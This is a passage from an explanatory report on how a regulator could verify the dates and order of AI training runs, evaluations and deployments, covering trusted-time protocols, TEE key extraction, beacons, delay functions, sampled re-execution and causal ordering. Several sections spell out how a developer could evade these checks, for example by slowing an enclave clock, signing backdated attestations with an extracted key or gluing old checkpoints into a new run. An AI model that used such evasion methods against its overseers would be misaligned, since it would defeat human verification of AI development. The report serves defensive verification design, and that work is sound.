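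Because the original implementation of Triad was closed-source, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) wrote their own version and attacked it in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. A Triad enclave works out its counter's speed from short exchanges with the time server. Adding 100 milliseconds to some of these exchanges made one enclave's clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

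The error then spread to the two honest machines. To keep time from running backwards, an interrupted Triad enclave adopts another enclave's time if that time is later than its own. The whole group therefore follows its fastest clock, and one compromised machine can set the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. If no time server corrected the error, a program that Triad was supposed to keep locked for the 90 days of the freeze would unlock after about 81 days.

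A developer that wants to backdate a run needs a slow clock. Delaying different messages made the compromised enclave's clock lose 91 milliseconds per second. This error doesn't spread to the other enclaves, and an enclave that often requests the time from them keeps correcting its clock. But the owner controls the operating system and can make the interruptions that trigger these requests rare. If a clock lost 91 milliseconds per second from the start of 10 January without correction, it would not reach 1 March until 6 March, which would give run R five extra days.

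### TriHaRd's consistency checks

In TriHaRd, which Bettinger and colleagues released in December 2025, the enclaves compare clocks but never copy each other's time. Each enclave sets its clock from an outside time server. It first measures its counter's speed over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so a short delay has much less effect on the measurement. Even if the operating system never interrupts it, an enclave must pass a new check at least every second or two, or it stops giving out timestamps.

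The protocol tolerates f bad hosts among 2f + 1, such as one among three or two among five. To pass a check, an enclave needs f others to confirm that their clocks agree with its own. An honest host can always get these confirmations because f other hosts are honest. A bad host can get at most f − 1 confirmations from other bad hosts, so it needs at least one from an honest host.

Many similar protocols need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, because a faulty machine can send conflicting false information to its partners. TriHaRd needs fewer because the hosts' owners can delay an enclave's messages but can't forge them.

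Bettinger and colleagues tested three enclaves, first without an attack and then with one bad host:

| Measure | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack, one machine | Grows by hundreds of microseconds a second or more | Within 50 microseconds |
| Error without an attack, several machines | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
| Error on the bad host when slowed down | Grows by 93 milliseconds a second | Within 130 microseconds |

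In Bettinger and colleagues' tests of TriHaRd, the malicious host could provide timestamps only 60 per cent of the time under attack, while the honest hosts could do so 99.98 per cent of the time. When the attack sped up the malicious host's clock instead, TriHaRd always cut the host off once its clock error exceeded the tolerance.

The attack results come from a single machine running all three enclaves and the time server. The cloud machines used for the other tests lacked a feature for detecting interruptions, which Bettinger and colleagues had to simulate. The results are good evidence that TriHaRd fixes Triad's known faults, but not that it would withstand a determined attack in a real data centre.

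For run R, the bigger problem is who owns the machines. The protocol tolerates an adversary controlling one of the three hosts, but the developer would control all three if they were in its data centre. The regulator would have to control at least two and place them nearby, because the checks need a fast network. With two trusted machines there, it could probably use their clocks without TriHaRd. TriHaRd makes more sense where several independent companies each run a host.

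Bettinger and colleagues also assume that an attacker wants the time service to keep working. But a developer hiding a training run might be happy for it to fail for a week. The regulator should therefore require the developer to explain any long gap in the timestamps.

### What happens if someone extracts the key

These protocols all assume that a TEE's keys stay inside the chip. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can extract them. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the latest security updates, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

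Researchers with an Intel attestation key could sign false reports that passed as genuine. They also ran GPU workloads without TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. They did not have to compromise the GPU, because the false processor report was enough to make the combined evidence misleading.

Anyone who holds the key can sign an entry with any date. If the developer extracts the key on 15 April, for example, it can sign a log entry dated 28 February, include the hash of the approved logging program, and pass all the regulator's checks. The developer can also answer live challenges by using the key to sign a fresh random number. A correct answer would still show that someone with the key had signed within those five seconds, but not that the approved program was running.

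If someone steals the signing key, only attestations lodged with an outside party before the theft keep their value as evidence. The same is true of timestamps when someone later breaks the scheme that produced them. If the regulator received an attestation for run R's last checkpoint on 28 February, someone who stole the key in April can't have forged it.

However, the regulator may not know when the theft happened. A developer that owns its servers has had physical access to them since delivery and would be unlikely to disclose that it had extracted a key. If the regulator learns in August that the developer extracted the key at some unknown time, it can no longer be sure that the approved program produced February's attestation. The outside timestamp still proves that the record existed on 28 February.

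The chip makers reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the research, maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view, and that Intel told them it can't fix its existing processors with an update. Gu and colleagues likewise treat sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, as outside what Nvidia's GPUs protect against.

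This limit is reasonable for the product's usual customers. A company that rents a cloud server can rely on the cloud provider to control physical access to it, and the TEE protects the company from other risks. The regulator is in a much worse position, because the people it is checking control physical access to the server.

According to Chuang and colleagues, some operators of TEE systems have responded by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only listed processors in known locations. Neither check would help with run R if the developer owned the data centre. The regulator would need its own seals, cameras or inspectors there, and would have to compile the list of processors from its own inspections.

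### The dispute over trusting chip makers' keys

Supporters of chip-signed evidence point out that much of the hardware already exists. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that some of their proposals might need only new firmware or drivers, because they use features that chips already have, such as TEEs. They expect location checks to be especially cheap. The other main attraction is privacy, since a chip could report the size of a workload or its hours of operation without giving the regulator the developer's data or model weights.

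In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe AICert, a working example that uses TPMs to sign a record linking a model's weights to the data, code and procedure that produced them. They argue that security features in modern hardware make a trusted third party unnecessary, but the verifier still has to trust whoever made the TPM and certified its key. They demonstrated AICert only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and they acknowledge that nobody had audited it or tested how well it resists attack.

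Critics doubt that rival states could accept these timestamps. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so if China were checking an American developer, it would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a signing key or asked for a hidden flaw in the chip. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Proving that a modern processor contains no such flaw is extremely difficult. Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

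Nvidia's system is particularly hard for outsiders to inspect. Nvidia hasn't published full specifications, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works from patents, open parts of the driver and intercepted messages. They found that it leaves some control data between the processor and GPU unencrypted. They couldn't determine whether one important data path was secure, because its software is closed. Attestation also depends on Nvidia's online services to check for revoked certificates and supply the expected hashes. In a dispute between governments, one side could order Nvidia to switch these services off.

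O'Gara and colleagues, who support this approach, acknowledge that protection against physical attack, possibly by states, is an open problem. They present their proposals as options to develop now, because new chips take years to reach the market.

The objection about rival states matters much less when a national regulator checks a company in its own country. An American regulator may trust Nvidia's keys, and it can send inspectors to the data centre. Its main concern is then the physical attack, and storing each day's attestations outside the building limits how much of the record someone with a stolen key could rewrite.

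Between rival states, each side could instead rely on its own equipment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed their network device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Two states could also have a chip from each country sign the same record, so that a false date would need both signatures. That would protect the date even if one country controlled its chip supplier, but both chips would still have to receive the right data.

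## Tying a date to the training run itself

A timestamp on run R's last checkpoint does not prove which run produced the file or when that run took place. The developer could have trained the model in an undeclared run the previous autumn and had the file timestamped in February.

The regulator can narrow this gap by making the run depend on a challenge value, which sets the earliest date the run could have started. It can also calculate the shortest time the run could have taken. It still has to re-run parts of the training to check that the developer's record describes a real computation.

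### Where challenge values come from

The regulator can send the developer a random number on 10 January. It knows when it generated the number, but a court or another government would have to take its word for that, and an employee could have leaked the number early.

A public randomness beacon publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) traces the idea to the computer scientist Michael Rabin, and warns that whoever runs a single-machine beacon, or breaks into it, can influence or predict its numbers. NIST's beacon, which Panossian used, has this weakness. Another beacon, drand, divides the work among several organisations, so no single one can predict a value. But if enough of them colluded, they could compute values in advance.

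The hash of a Bitcoin block also works, because nobody knows it until a miner finds the block. The block's timestamp may be up to two hours ahead of true time, so the regulator has to subtract two hours. For example, a block dated 14:40 sets a not-before time of 12:40.

Hashing several of these values together is safest. To compute the hash early, someone would have to predict every value, so the date is reliable if at least one source is honest.

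### Making the training depend on the value

The value dates the training only if it changes the weights. The easiest way to arrange that is through the random seed, a number from which software generates all the random choices in a run. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the seed controls how the data is grouped into batches, the initial weights, and dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal outputs to zero.

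Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute the seed from the data itself, so that a developer can't choose a convenient starting point or data order. They were trying to prove which data a model was trained on, and their seed contains no challenge value. Adding one, b, gives

s = H(b, H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

where d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data and r is a short number that the developer picks, so that it can try several seeds. One public function turns s into the initial weights, and another turns it into the data order. Changing a single bit of b changes both completely.

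The regulator can then check that run R used the value:

1. It recomputes s from the challenge value, the data hashes and r.
2. It generates the initial weights from s and compares their hash with the developer's first commitment.
3. It generates the data order and re-runs the first stretch of training, which should lead to the developer's next checkpoint.

Without the third step, the developer could commit to the correct initial weights, throw them away, and present a model it had trained months before.

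Choi and colleagues also found a way to check the data order throughout the run. Language models temporarily fit the data they have just seen better than other data, so if the developer reports the true order, each checkpoint should best fit the data used immediately before it. Using 1 per cent of the data, the new tests would require the verifier to do only about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. In experiments on models with up to a billion weights, the effect was stronger in larger models but weakened towards the end of training.

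A not-before date for run R doesn't cover earlier training that contributed to it. If R started from an existing model, the seed would date only the new training. Even with fresh initial weights, the developer could have trained another model earlier and used its output as training data. Choi and colleagues' method also excludes reinforcement learning, whose data isn't known in advance because the model produces much of it during training.

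The regulator can introduce new challenge values during the run. Choi and colleagues compute a new seed whenever new data arrives, and each seed could include the latest beacon value. Suppose the data order for run R's last stretch depends on a value published on 26 February, and the resulting checkpoint has a timestamp from 28 February. If the regulator re-runs that stretch and gets the same checkpoint, the developer must have computed it between those dates.

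The developer has to arrange this before the run starts. If it used an ordinary seed in January, it can't add a beacon value in June without training the model again.

### The shortest time a run could take

Dividing a run's total operations by the most its chips could perform each second gives the shortest time in which it could have finished:

minimum time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip)

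Training a dense language model, which uses all its weights on every token (word fragment), takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token in the training data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example. It took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to figures from Meta cited by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training, so the minimum is

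3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.3 million seconds ≈ 27 days

If run R was the same size and its last checkpoint existed by 28 February, it must have started by about 1 February. If it also depended from the start on a value published on 10 January, it can't have finished before about 5 February.

Real runs take longer than the minimum, sometimes much longer. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100s for 27.8 days. Their figures imply about 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, which those chips could have done in 26 hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The run took about 26 times as long, mostly because the team used slower software that makes every step exactly repeatable. The true minimum is lower than 26 hours, since the training used mainly 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at about twice that rate.

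The calculation can therefore show that a claimed run was impossibly short, but not that a run took as long as claimed. It also depends on an honest count of the chips. If the developer in the Llama-sized example had secretly used twice as many, the minimum would fall to 13 days.

### Verifiable delay functions

More chips can speed up each step of training, but no step can start until the previous one has produced its weights. Training Open-1B took 80,957 steps. A verifiable delay function (VDF) is a calculation designed so that its steps must also be done in order. It takes a long time to compute and extra processors barely speed it up, but anyone can check the result quickly.

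The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. Starting from a number x, the computer squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number N, and repeats this T times:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so if the fastest available hardware takes a microsecond per squaring, 86.4 billion squarings take at least a day. The computer then produces a short proof that y is correct. Someone who knows the prime factors of N can skip nearly all of this work, so the developer must not choose N.

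The result shows that a certain amount of sequential work took place, but not when. The developer could have done the day's worth of squaring yesterday or two years ago. To get a calendar date, the regulator has to tie the start or end of the calculation to a known date and then guess how fast the developer's hardware was.

For example, the developer could start a VDF from the hash of run R's last checkpoint and on 8 June present a result that would take 100 days of squaring at the speed the regulator assumes. This would date the checkpoint to 28 February or earlier. But if the developer's hardware was 10 per cent faster, the work took only 91 days, and the checkpoint could date from 9 March, during the freeze. An ordinary timestamp would avoid this problem.

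VDFs are more useful for stopping a developer from quickly faking a long training history. The hash of Monday's checkpoint could be the input to a day-long VDF whose output helps set Wednesday's data order. Faking seven weeks of such records would take weeks of squaring, although the developer's training chips could be idle for most of that time.

Verifiable delay functions (VDFs) can also protect a beacon from manipulation. A miner who dislikes a block's hash can discard the block and give up the reward. This doesn't affect a not-before date, but it could help a developer if the hash determines which parts of its run the regulator will check. If a VDF of the hash determines them instead, the miner can't learn the result in time to decide whether to discard the block.

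### From Proof-of-Learning to sealed transcripts

A developer could satisfy all these limits and still make up what happened between the first and last checkpoints. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, as Shavit points out, so the regulator has to check a sample.

Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt. The trainer saved checkpoints at regular intervals, and a verifier re-ran the intervals with the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that forged intervals would show unusually large changes. Because the same training steps give slightly different results on different hardware, the verifier accepted small differences.

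Both choices turned out to be exploitable. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises later research in which forgeries avoided the largest-change check and stayed within the tolerance. In tests reported in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a targeted attack got past Proof-of-Learning even when every interval was one step long.

The original scheme was also designed for a different kind of dispute, over who owns a model. Choi and colleagues note that it is meant to stop only forgers who use less computation than the original training run. A developer hiding an illegal run might be willing to use more.

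Newer schemes keep the idea of re-running samples but choose them at random, after the developer has committed to the whole record. For run R, this would work as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and commits to a checkpoint at the end of each, with an outside timestamp.
2. When the run ends, it seals the record by committing to the complete list of checkpoints.
3. The next value from a public beacon picks the segments to check.
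4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments. The regulator checks their hashes, re-runs the training and compares the results.

The checkpoints have to contain more than weights, since a re-run from the weights alone could diverge from the original run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the states of the optimiser (the program that updates the weights) and the random-number generator, and the position in the data.

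Xia and colleagues choose the segments by hashing the first drand value after the seal together with the last commitment in the record. They warn that this fails if the developer can prepare several sealed records, wait for the beacon, and submit whichever one gets the easiest check. The rule that the regulator accepts commitments from only one registered account would also help.

Choosing the segments too early is also risky. The design in *SciCheck* reveals its choices at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data). Once it has revealed all the planned checks, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without being caught. Choosing the segments at the end of the run prevents this, but the developer then has to store every checkpoint.

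### The chance of catching a false segment

Suppose a share s of the segments is false and the regulator re-runs k segments chosen at random. Each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

This assumes that a false segment always fails when someone re-runs it.

| Share of the run that is false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
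|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of segments the regulator must re-run depends on the share that is fabricated and hardly at all on the length of the run. If run R had 1,000 segments and 10 per cent were fabricated, the regulator could detect this by re-running about 30 segments.

A developer that wants to falsify a date may need only one false segment. Suppose it secretly trained a model last autumn. In January it starts a genuine run from the regulator's challenge value, continues for a few days, and then switches to the autumn checkpoints. Choi and colleagues call this a gluing attack. Every segment is real training except the one at the join, and checking 299 of 1,000 segments at random would find it only 30 per cent of the time.

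As part of the defence, the regulator can check with almost no computation that the hash at the end of each segment matches the one at the start of the next, and that the final hash matches the finished model. *SciCheck*'s protocol doesn't yet require these checks, so a trainer could submit segments from one run and the model from another.

With the chain intact, the switch has to happen inside a segment, where it will usually cause an abnormally large change in the weights. The regulator can measure the change across every segment and re-run the outliers. The developer could spread the change over many small steps by inventing checkpoints in between, but invented checkpoints failed Choi and colleagues' test of how well a model fits its latest data. Adding false segments also makes random checks more likely to find one. If the data order changes daily with a new beacon value, the autumn checkpoints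 should fail as well, because the developer trained them on data in a different order.

Checking only outliers would repeat Proof-of-Learning's mistake. Xia and colleagues altered 15 steps across three 200-step runs by setting too high a value for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Ranking the steps by how unusual they looked put 9 of the 15 in the top 15 per cent. When they skipped 15 updates instead, the ranking detected only one. The regulator should therefore choose some segments because they look unusual and others at random.

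### Getting the same result twice

Re-running a segment is convincing only if an honest segment produces the same result when repeated. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different kinds of chip add them in different orders. These differences can grow over many steps.

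The regulator can accept small differences, as Proof-of-Learning did, or the developer can use software that always calculates in the same order. Xia and colleagues used such software and exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The regulator would need matching chips and software. Recording the run this way also made training a 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50 per cent slower.

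Donaghy and colleagues went further with Open-1B, which lets anyone replay any training step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and they invite the public to divide up the checking. Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software. A developer would be unlikely to accept that cost for a large run, or to publish the run's data.

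Su and colleagues instead allow for differences between chips, but first measure how much honest runs differ. They compare the updates made during training rather than the finished weights. This added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Their method covers only further training of existing models, and it relies on a committee of checkers, most of whom must be honest.

### Systems that record or check training

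*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, proposes a way to avoid giving the verifier large numbers of checkpoints. A program on the trainer's own computers takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and adds it to a signed chain. It also re-runs about 1 per cent of the updates on the spot, and the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. By the formula above, if a trainer falsified 299 updates, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the program re-ran at least one of them.

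When Liu and Sharma trained a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took up to 1.19 times as long as normal and used up to 1.11 times the memory. That overhead is small, but a large run uses thousands of GPUs, and the result doesn't show how the overhead would grow.

The fast version also assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate the recording program, whose code is scrambled to prevent this. That is a big assumption when the trainer controls the computer. If the developer of run R broke the protection, it could sign a record of training that never happened. Liu and Sharma describe a stronger version that would use cryptographic proofs instead, but they didn't measure its overhead.

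*Training Witnesses* needs one change to date run R. Its random number determines which updates to re-run but doesn't affect the training, so a developer could repeat an old run under a new number, get the same weights, and have a valid record with a later date. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the initial weights, which it already has to know, to be generated from a fresh challenge value.

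In *SciCheck* (November 2026), the verifier does the re-running. Its tests covered 2,700 training runs by honest and dishonest trainers, on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. When a dishonest trainer fabricated half the run, ten checks always caught it. When 10 per cent was fabricated, 31 to 47 per cent of runs passed, while the formula predicts at most 35 per cent. Most of the difference came from unlucky draws, but one run passed because the tolerance was too loose for a segment the trainer had only partly computed.

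Checking one submission's segments took under 1.5 seconds. The complete procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison. The tests drew the segments at the start of each run and didn't include the public ledger, so they provide little evidence about the timing of the commitments, which matters most for proving a date.

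Xia and colleagues tested a complete audit on a much larger model, with 7 billion weights, but over only 100 training steps. They planted two false reports and a skipped update. The verifier checked ten randomly chosen steps one at a time and found one of the false reports on the eighth. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

| System | Largest relevant test | Measured cost | What the regulator has to rely on |
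|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | 2.02 billion weights, 2 GPUs | Up to 1.19 times the training time | A recording program the developer can't alter |
| SciCheck | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 retrainings for the verifier | Checks that stay secret until the run is sealed |
| ReplayAudit | 7 billion weights, 100 steps | 13 to 50 per cent more training time | Matching chips and software |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion weights, 48 GPUs | About 5 times the training cost | Enough people to replay the steps |

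None of these tests proved a date. The ReplayAudit prototype, for instance, used random numbers generated on a local computer, and no outside party confirmed when the record was sealed. But the re-execution worked, and a developer could combine it with existing beacon values and timestamps.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All the re-running above requires the developer to show someone its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it proves cryptographically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it.

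The term covers two kinds of evidence, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes: proofs that the developer performed each update correctly, and proofs that a finished model has some property. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of the second kind. The developer commits to a model, the auditor picks test inputs, and the proof shows how well the model performs on them. The method is practical because the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. However, it can't date the training run, because the proof contains no information about the run.

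Proving every update has been far too slow for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite an outside estimate that such methods would make frontier training about 500,000 times as expensive.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a method that would reduce the training overhead to between 2 and 10 per cent for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The developer would train normally, using software that gives repeatable results, and publish hashes of the intermediate calculations along the way. Devices on the network cables would separately hash the traffic between the computers. An auditor would later pick training steps at random, and the developer would re-run them and prove that randomly selected numbers in the results matched both sets of hashes. If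 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, a check of 4,605 would have only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error.

The proposal would also give run R a not-before date. After the developer has committed to its data and initial weights, the auditor picks random items from that data for the first training step. The developer can't take that step until it knows the auditor's choice, and the rest of the run has to continue from the result. The network devices would also help with dates, in the same way as the device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed.

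These costs are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. They say nobody has done this with this kind of proof for a model of even a million weights. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Many of the most capable models use at least one of these, so for now a regulator that wants to check a run like R would have to re-run segments and find a secure place to do it.

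## Establishing which event came first, and whether it caused the next

Suppose the developer also claims that it tested run R's model for dangerous abilities before deploying it to users. It shows the regulator an evaluation report timestamped 10 March and a deployment record timestamped 12 March. The order of these dates doesn't prove the claim, because both are existed-by dates and either record may be older than its timestamp. The developer could have deployed the model and written the deployment record on 5 March, tested the model on 9 March, and waited until 12 March to have the deployment record timestamped.

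Two existed-by dates can't establish the order, however far apart they are, because neither limits how old its record is. Two not-before dates can't establish it either, because each record could have been made at any later time.

### Comparing an existed-by date with a not-before date

The regulator needs one date of each kind. Event A came before event B if

A's existed-by date < B's not-before date

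An outside timestamp can supply the existed-by date for the evaluation report. The deployment record gets its not-before date from a challenge value, as a training run does. The table shows three possible results when each record has both dates:

| Evaluation report made between | Deployment record made between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 on 9 March and 14:00 on 10 March | 09:00 and 09:20 on 12 March | The report came first, by at least 43 hours |
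| 09:00 on 9 March and 17:50 on 10 March | 16:00 and 20:00 on 10 March | The order is unproved |
| 09:00 and 14:00 on 13 March | 09:00 and 09:20 on 12 March | The deployment record came first |

In the second row, the two periods overlap for 1 hour and 50 minutes. The developer might have finished the report at 16:30 and the deployment record at 17:00, or the other way round. Its claim about the order may be true, but these dates can't prove it.

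The rule orders the records, but not necessarily the events they describe. A challenge value in the deployment record limits only the record's date, as it does in a report on a training run. The record dates the deployment only if the deployment can't happen without it, for example because the servers keep the model closed to users until they receive a signed record containing the value. The regulator should also look for outside evidence of an earlier deployment, such as a customer's dated copies of the model's answers.

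### Waiting until the order is certain

Google's engineers had a similar problem with Spanner, a database with copies in data centres around the world. The servers' clocks never agree exactly, but if one transaction finishes before another starts, the first must get the earlier timestamp, even if servers on different continents handle the two.

Corbett, Dean and colleagues explain in *Spanner* (2012) that a server asking for the time gets the earliest and latest that the true time could be. Each server compares its clock with GPS receivers and atomic clocks every 30 seconds. Google assumes the clock may drift by 200 microseconds per second between comparisons, or up to 6 milliseconds in total. Communication delays add about 1 millisecond, so the possible error in either direction grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds before each new comparison.

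Spanner then waits out the uncertainty:

1. It gives the transaction a timestamp, s, no earlier than the latest time that it could be now.
2. It waits until even the earliest possible time is later than s.
3. It lets users see the result.

Suppose a server's clock reads noon and could be wrong by 4 milliseconds. The server sets the timestamp s to 4 milliseconds after noon and waits until its clock reads just over 8 milliseconds after noon. By then, s is certainly in the past. Any transaction that starts afterwards gets a timestamp no earlier than the true time, so its timestamp must be later than s.

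The developer can do the same thing more slowly. Suppose it submits the evaluation report to OpenTimestamps at noon on 10 March and gets an existed-by date of 17:50. If it deploys the model using a challenge value published at 16:00, the case falls in the second row of the table. If it waits and uses a value that a trusted beacon publishes at 18:00, it can prove the order, because the value was published ten minutes after the existed-by date. If it uses a Bitcoin block's hash instead, it needs a block dated after 19:50 because of the two-hour allowance.

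Google can trust Spanner's clocks because it runs them itself, but a regulator would have no reason to trust a developer's clocks. Waiting still works with any outside source of time whose maximum error is known. A rule that requires evaluation before deployment could specify a gap of one day between the two, which would cover the error of every timestamping method discussed so far.

### Ordering events without clocks

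Some events have an obvious order even without dates. A reply to a letter must come after the letter, whatever the postmarks say. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, turned this idea into a definition. It applies to a set of processes, each of which does one thing after another and sends messages to the others. A process could be a computer program or, for run R, a team of people. Event a "happened before" event b if any of these is true:

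- Both took place in the same process, and a came first.
- a was the sending of a message, and b was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other in this sense, even if they occurred at different times. For example, an evaluator might finish a test on Monday and an engineer might load the model onto a server on Thursday. If no chain of messages connects the two events, they are concurrent, and their order can't be determined from the messages.

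Lamport also introduced logical clocks, counters that follow the happened-before relation. Each process adds one to its counter for every event and attaches the new number to every message it sends. When a process receives a message, it raises its counter to the attached number if that is higher, then adds one.

A vector clock, which Mattern describes in *Logical Time*, keeps a separate count for every process. A process adds one to its own count for each event. When it receives a message, it also compares its counts with the attached ones and keeps the higher number in each position. For run R, the three counts could belong to the evaluators, the release team and the servers:

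| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators finish the tests | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Evaluators send their report | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Servers load the model | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Release team receives the report | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Release team sends the go-ahead | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| Servers receive the go-ahead | 5 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Servers open the model to users | 6 | (2, 2, 3) |

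One event happened before another if no number in its vector is higher than the number in the same position in the other's vector, and at least one is lower. The tests, at (1, 0, 0), therefore happened before the servers opened the model to users, at (2, 2, 3). Loading the model, at (0, 0, 1), and sending the report, at (2, 0, 0), are concurrent because each has a higher number than the other in one position. The logical clock numbers these two events 1 and 2, which could wrongly suggest that the servers loaded the model first. A lower logical number shows only that the event with the higher number did not happen before the event with the lower one.

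*Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* (Schwarz and Mattern, 1992) explains that vectors contain more information because each one is a compact form of an event's causal history, the set of all earlier events that could have affected it. A vector needs one number per process, so Mattern considers vector clocks impractical, or at least resource-intensive, for large systems. That would be a problem for the thousands of servers in a training run, but not for the few teams involved in deploying a model.

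A bigger problem for the regulator is that both kinds of clock depend on honest counting. The developer controls all three counters in the table and could write any numbers it liked. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Causal Ordering* (2021) proves that if direct messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, no method can guarantee delivering them in causal order, even if only one participant misbehaves. It also gives two methods that work if the network has a maximum delivery time.

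### Hash links as evidence of order

Hashes give evidence of order that is much harder to fake than a counter. If the deployment record contains the evaluation report's hash, the report's content was final before the deployment record was complete, because nobody can write a report to fit an existing hash. The regulator can check this without any dates. Bayer and colleagues consider linking each entry to the previous one the most straightforward method for records such as laboratory notebooks, where the exact sequence of entries matters.

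Hash links also let one record's date limit another's. Suppose the evaluation report contains a challenge value from 9 March, and the deployment record contains the report's hash and was timestamped on 12 March. The report must have existed by 12 March, even if nobody timestamped it separately, and the deployment record can't have been complete before 9 March. In a long chain of linked records, a few outside dates can limit the dates of all the records between them.

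Investigators of computer crime use similar reasoning. Willassen's *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* describes earlier work by Gladyshev that places an event between a cause and an effect with known dates. Willassen uses causal links to test the clock. In one example, an event has a timestamp of 9 February 2003, but another event that depends on it is dated 12 December 2002, so the computer's clock can't have been right the whole time. A clock that passes this test may still be wrong, because if it had been set back by two months before the first event occurred, all the timestamps would still be in order.

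Szalachowski points out that two tokens from the same timestamp authority can similarly prove that it misbehaved, if the second depends on the first but has an earlier time. To use this check on run R, the developer would have to put the evaluation report's token in the deployment record before getting the record stamped. Including only the report's hash would not be enough, because the developer might have stamped the report long after writing it.

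A hash link doesn't show that anyone read the report. A script could copy the latest report's hash into every deployment record, and the link would look the same as if a manager had studied the report. The link also doesn't show that the report influenced the deployment or that it was the only version. The developer may have run the tests five times and linked the most favourable report. To find the other four, the regulator would need to require the developer to register each test before running it.

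### Events outside the log

A log also can't show the effect of a conversation that nobody recorded. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first, because it has no record of the phone call.

*Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) describes a factory where one program reports fires in a furnace and another reports when they are out. A fire starts, goes out and starts again, but the "fire out" message arrives after both fire reports, so a third program wrongly treats the fire as out. The messaging system can't correct the mistake, because the two later messages are connected only through the fire, which is outside the system.

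For run R, the release manager might phone the server team on 8 March and tell it to deploy the model whatever the tests show. The log would contain only the report of 10 March and the written go-ahead that followed. In Lamport's remedy, the caller passes on the first request's timestamp so that the friend can ask for a later one. Cheriton and Skeen suggest version numbers for a similar purpose. The developer could likewise forbid staff to act on a phone call unless the caller gives the number of a written approval. That would prevent honest mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a manager who wanted to keep the call secret.

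### Plans and results in a preregistered study

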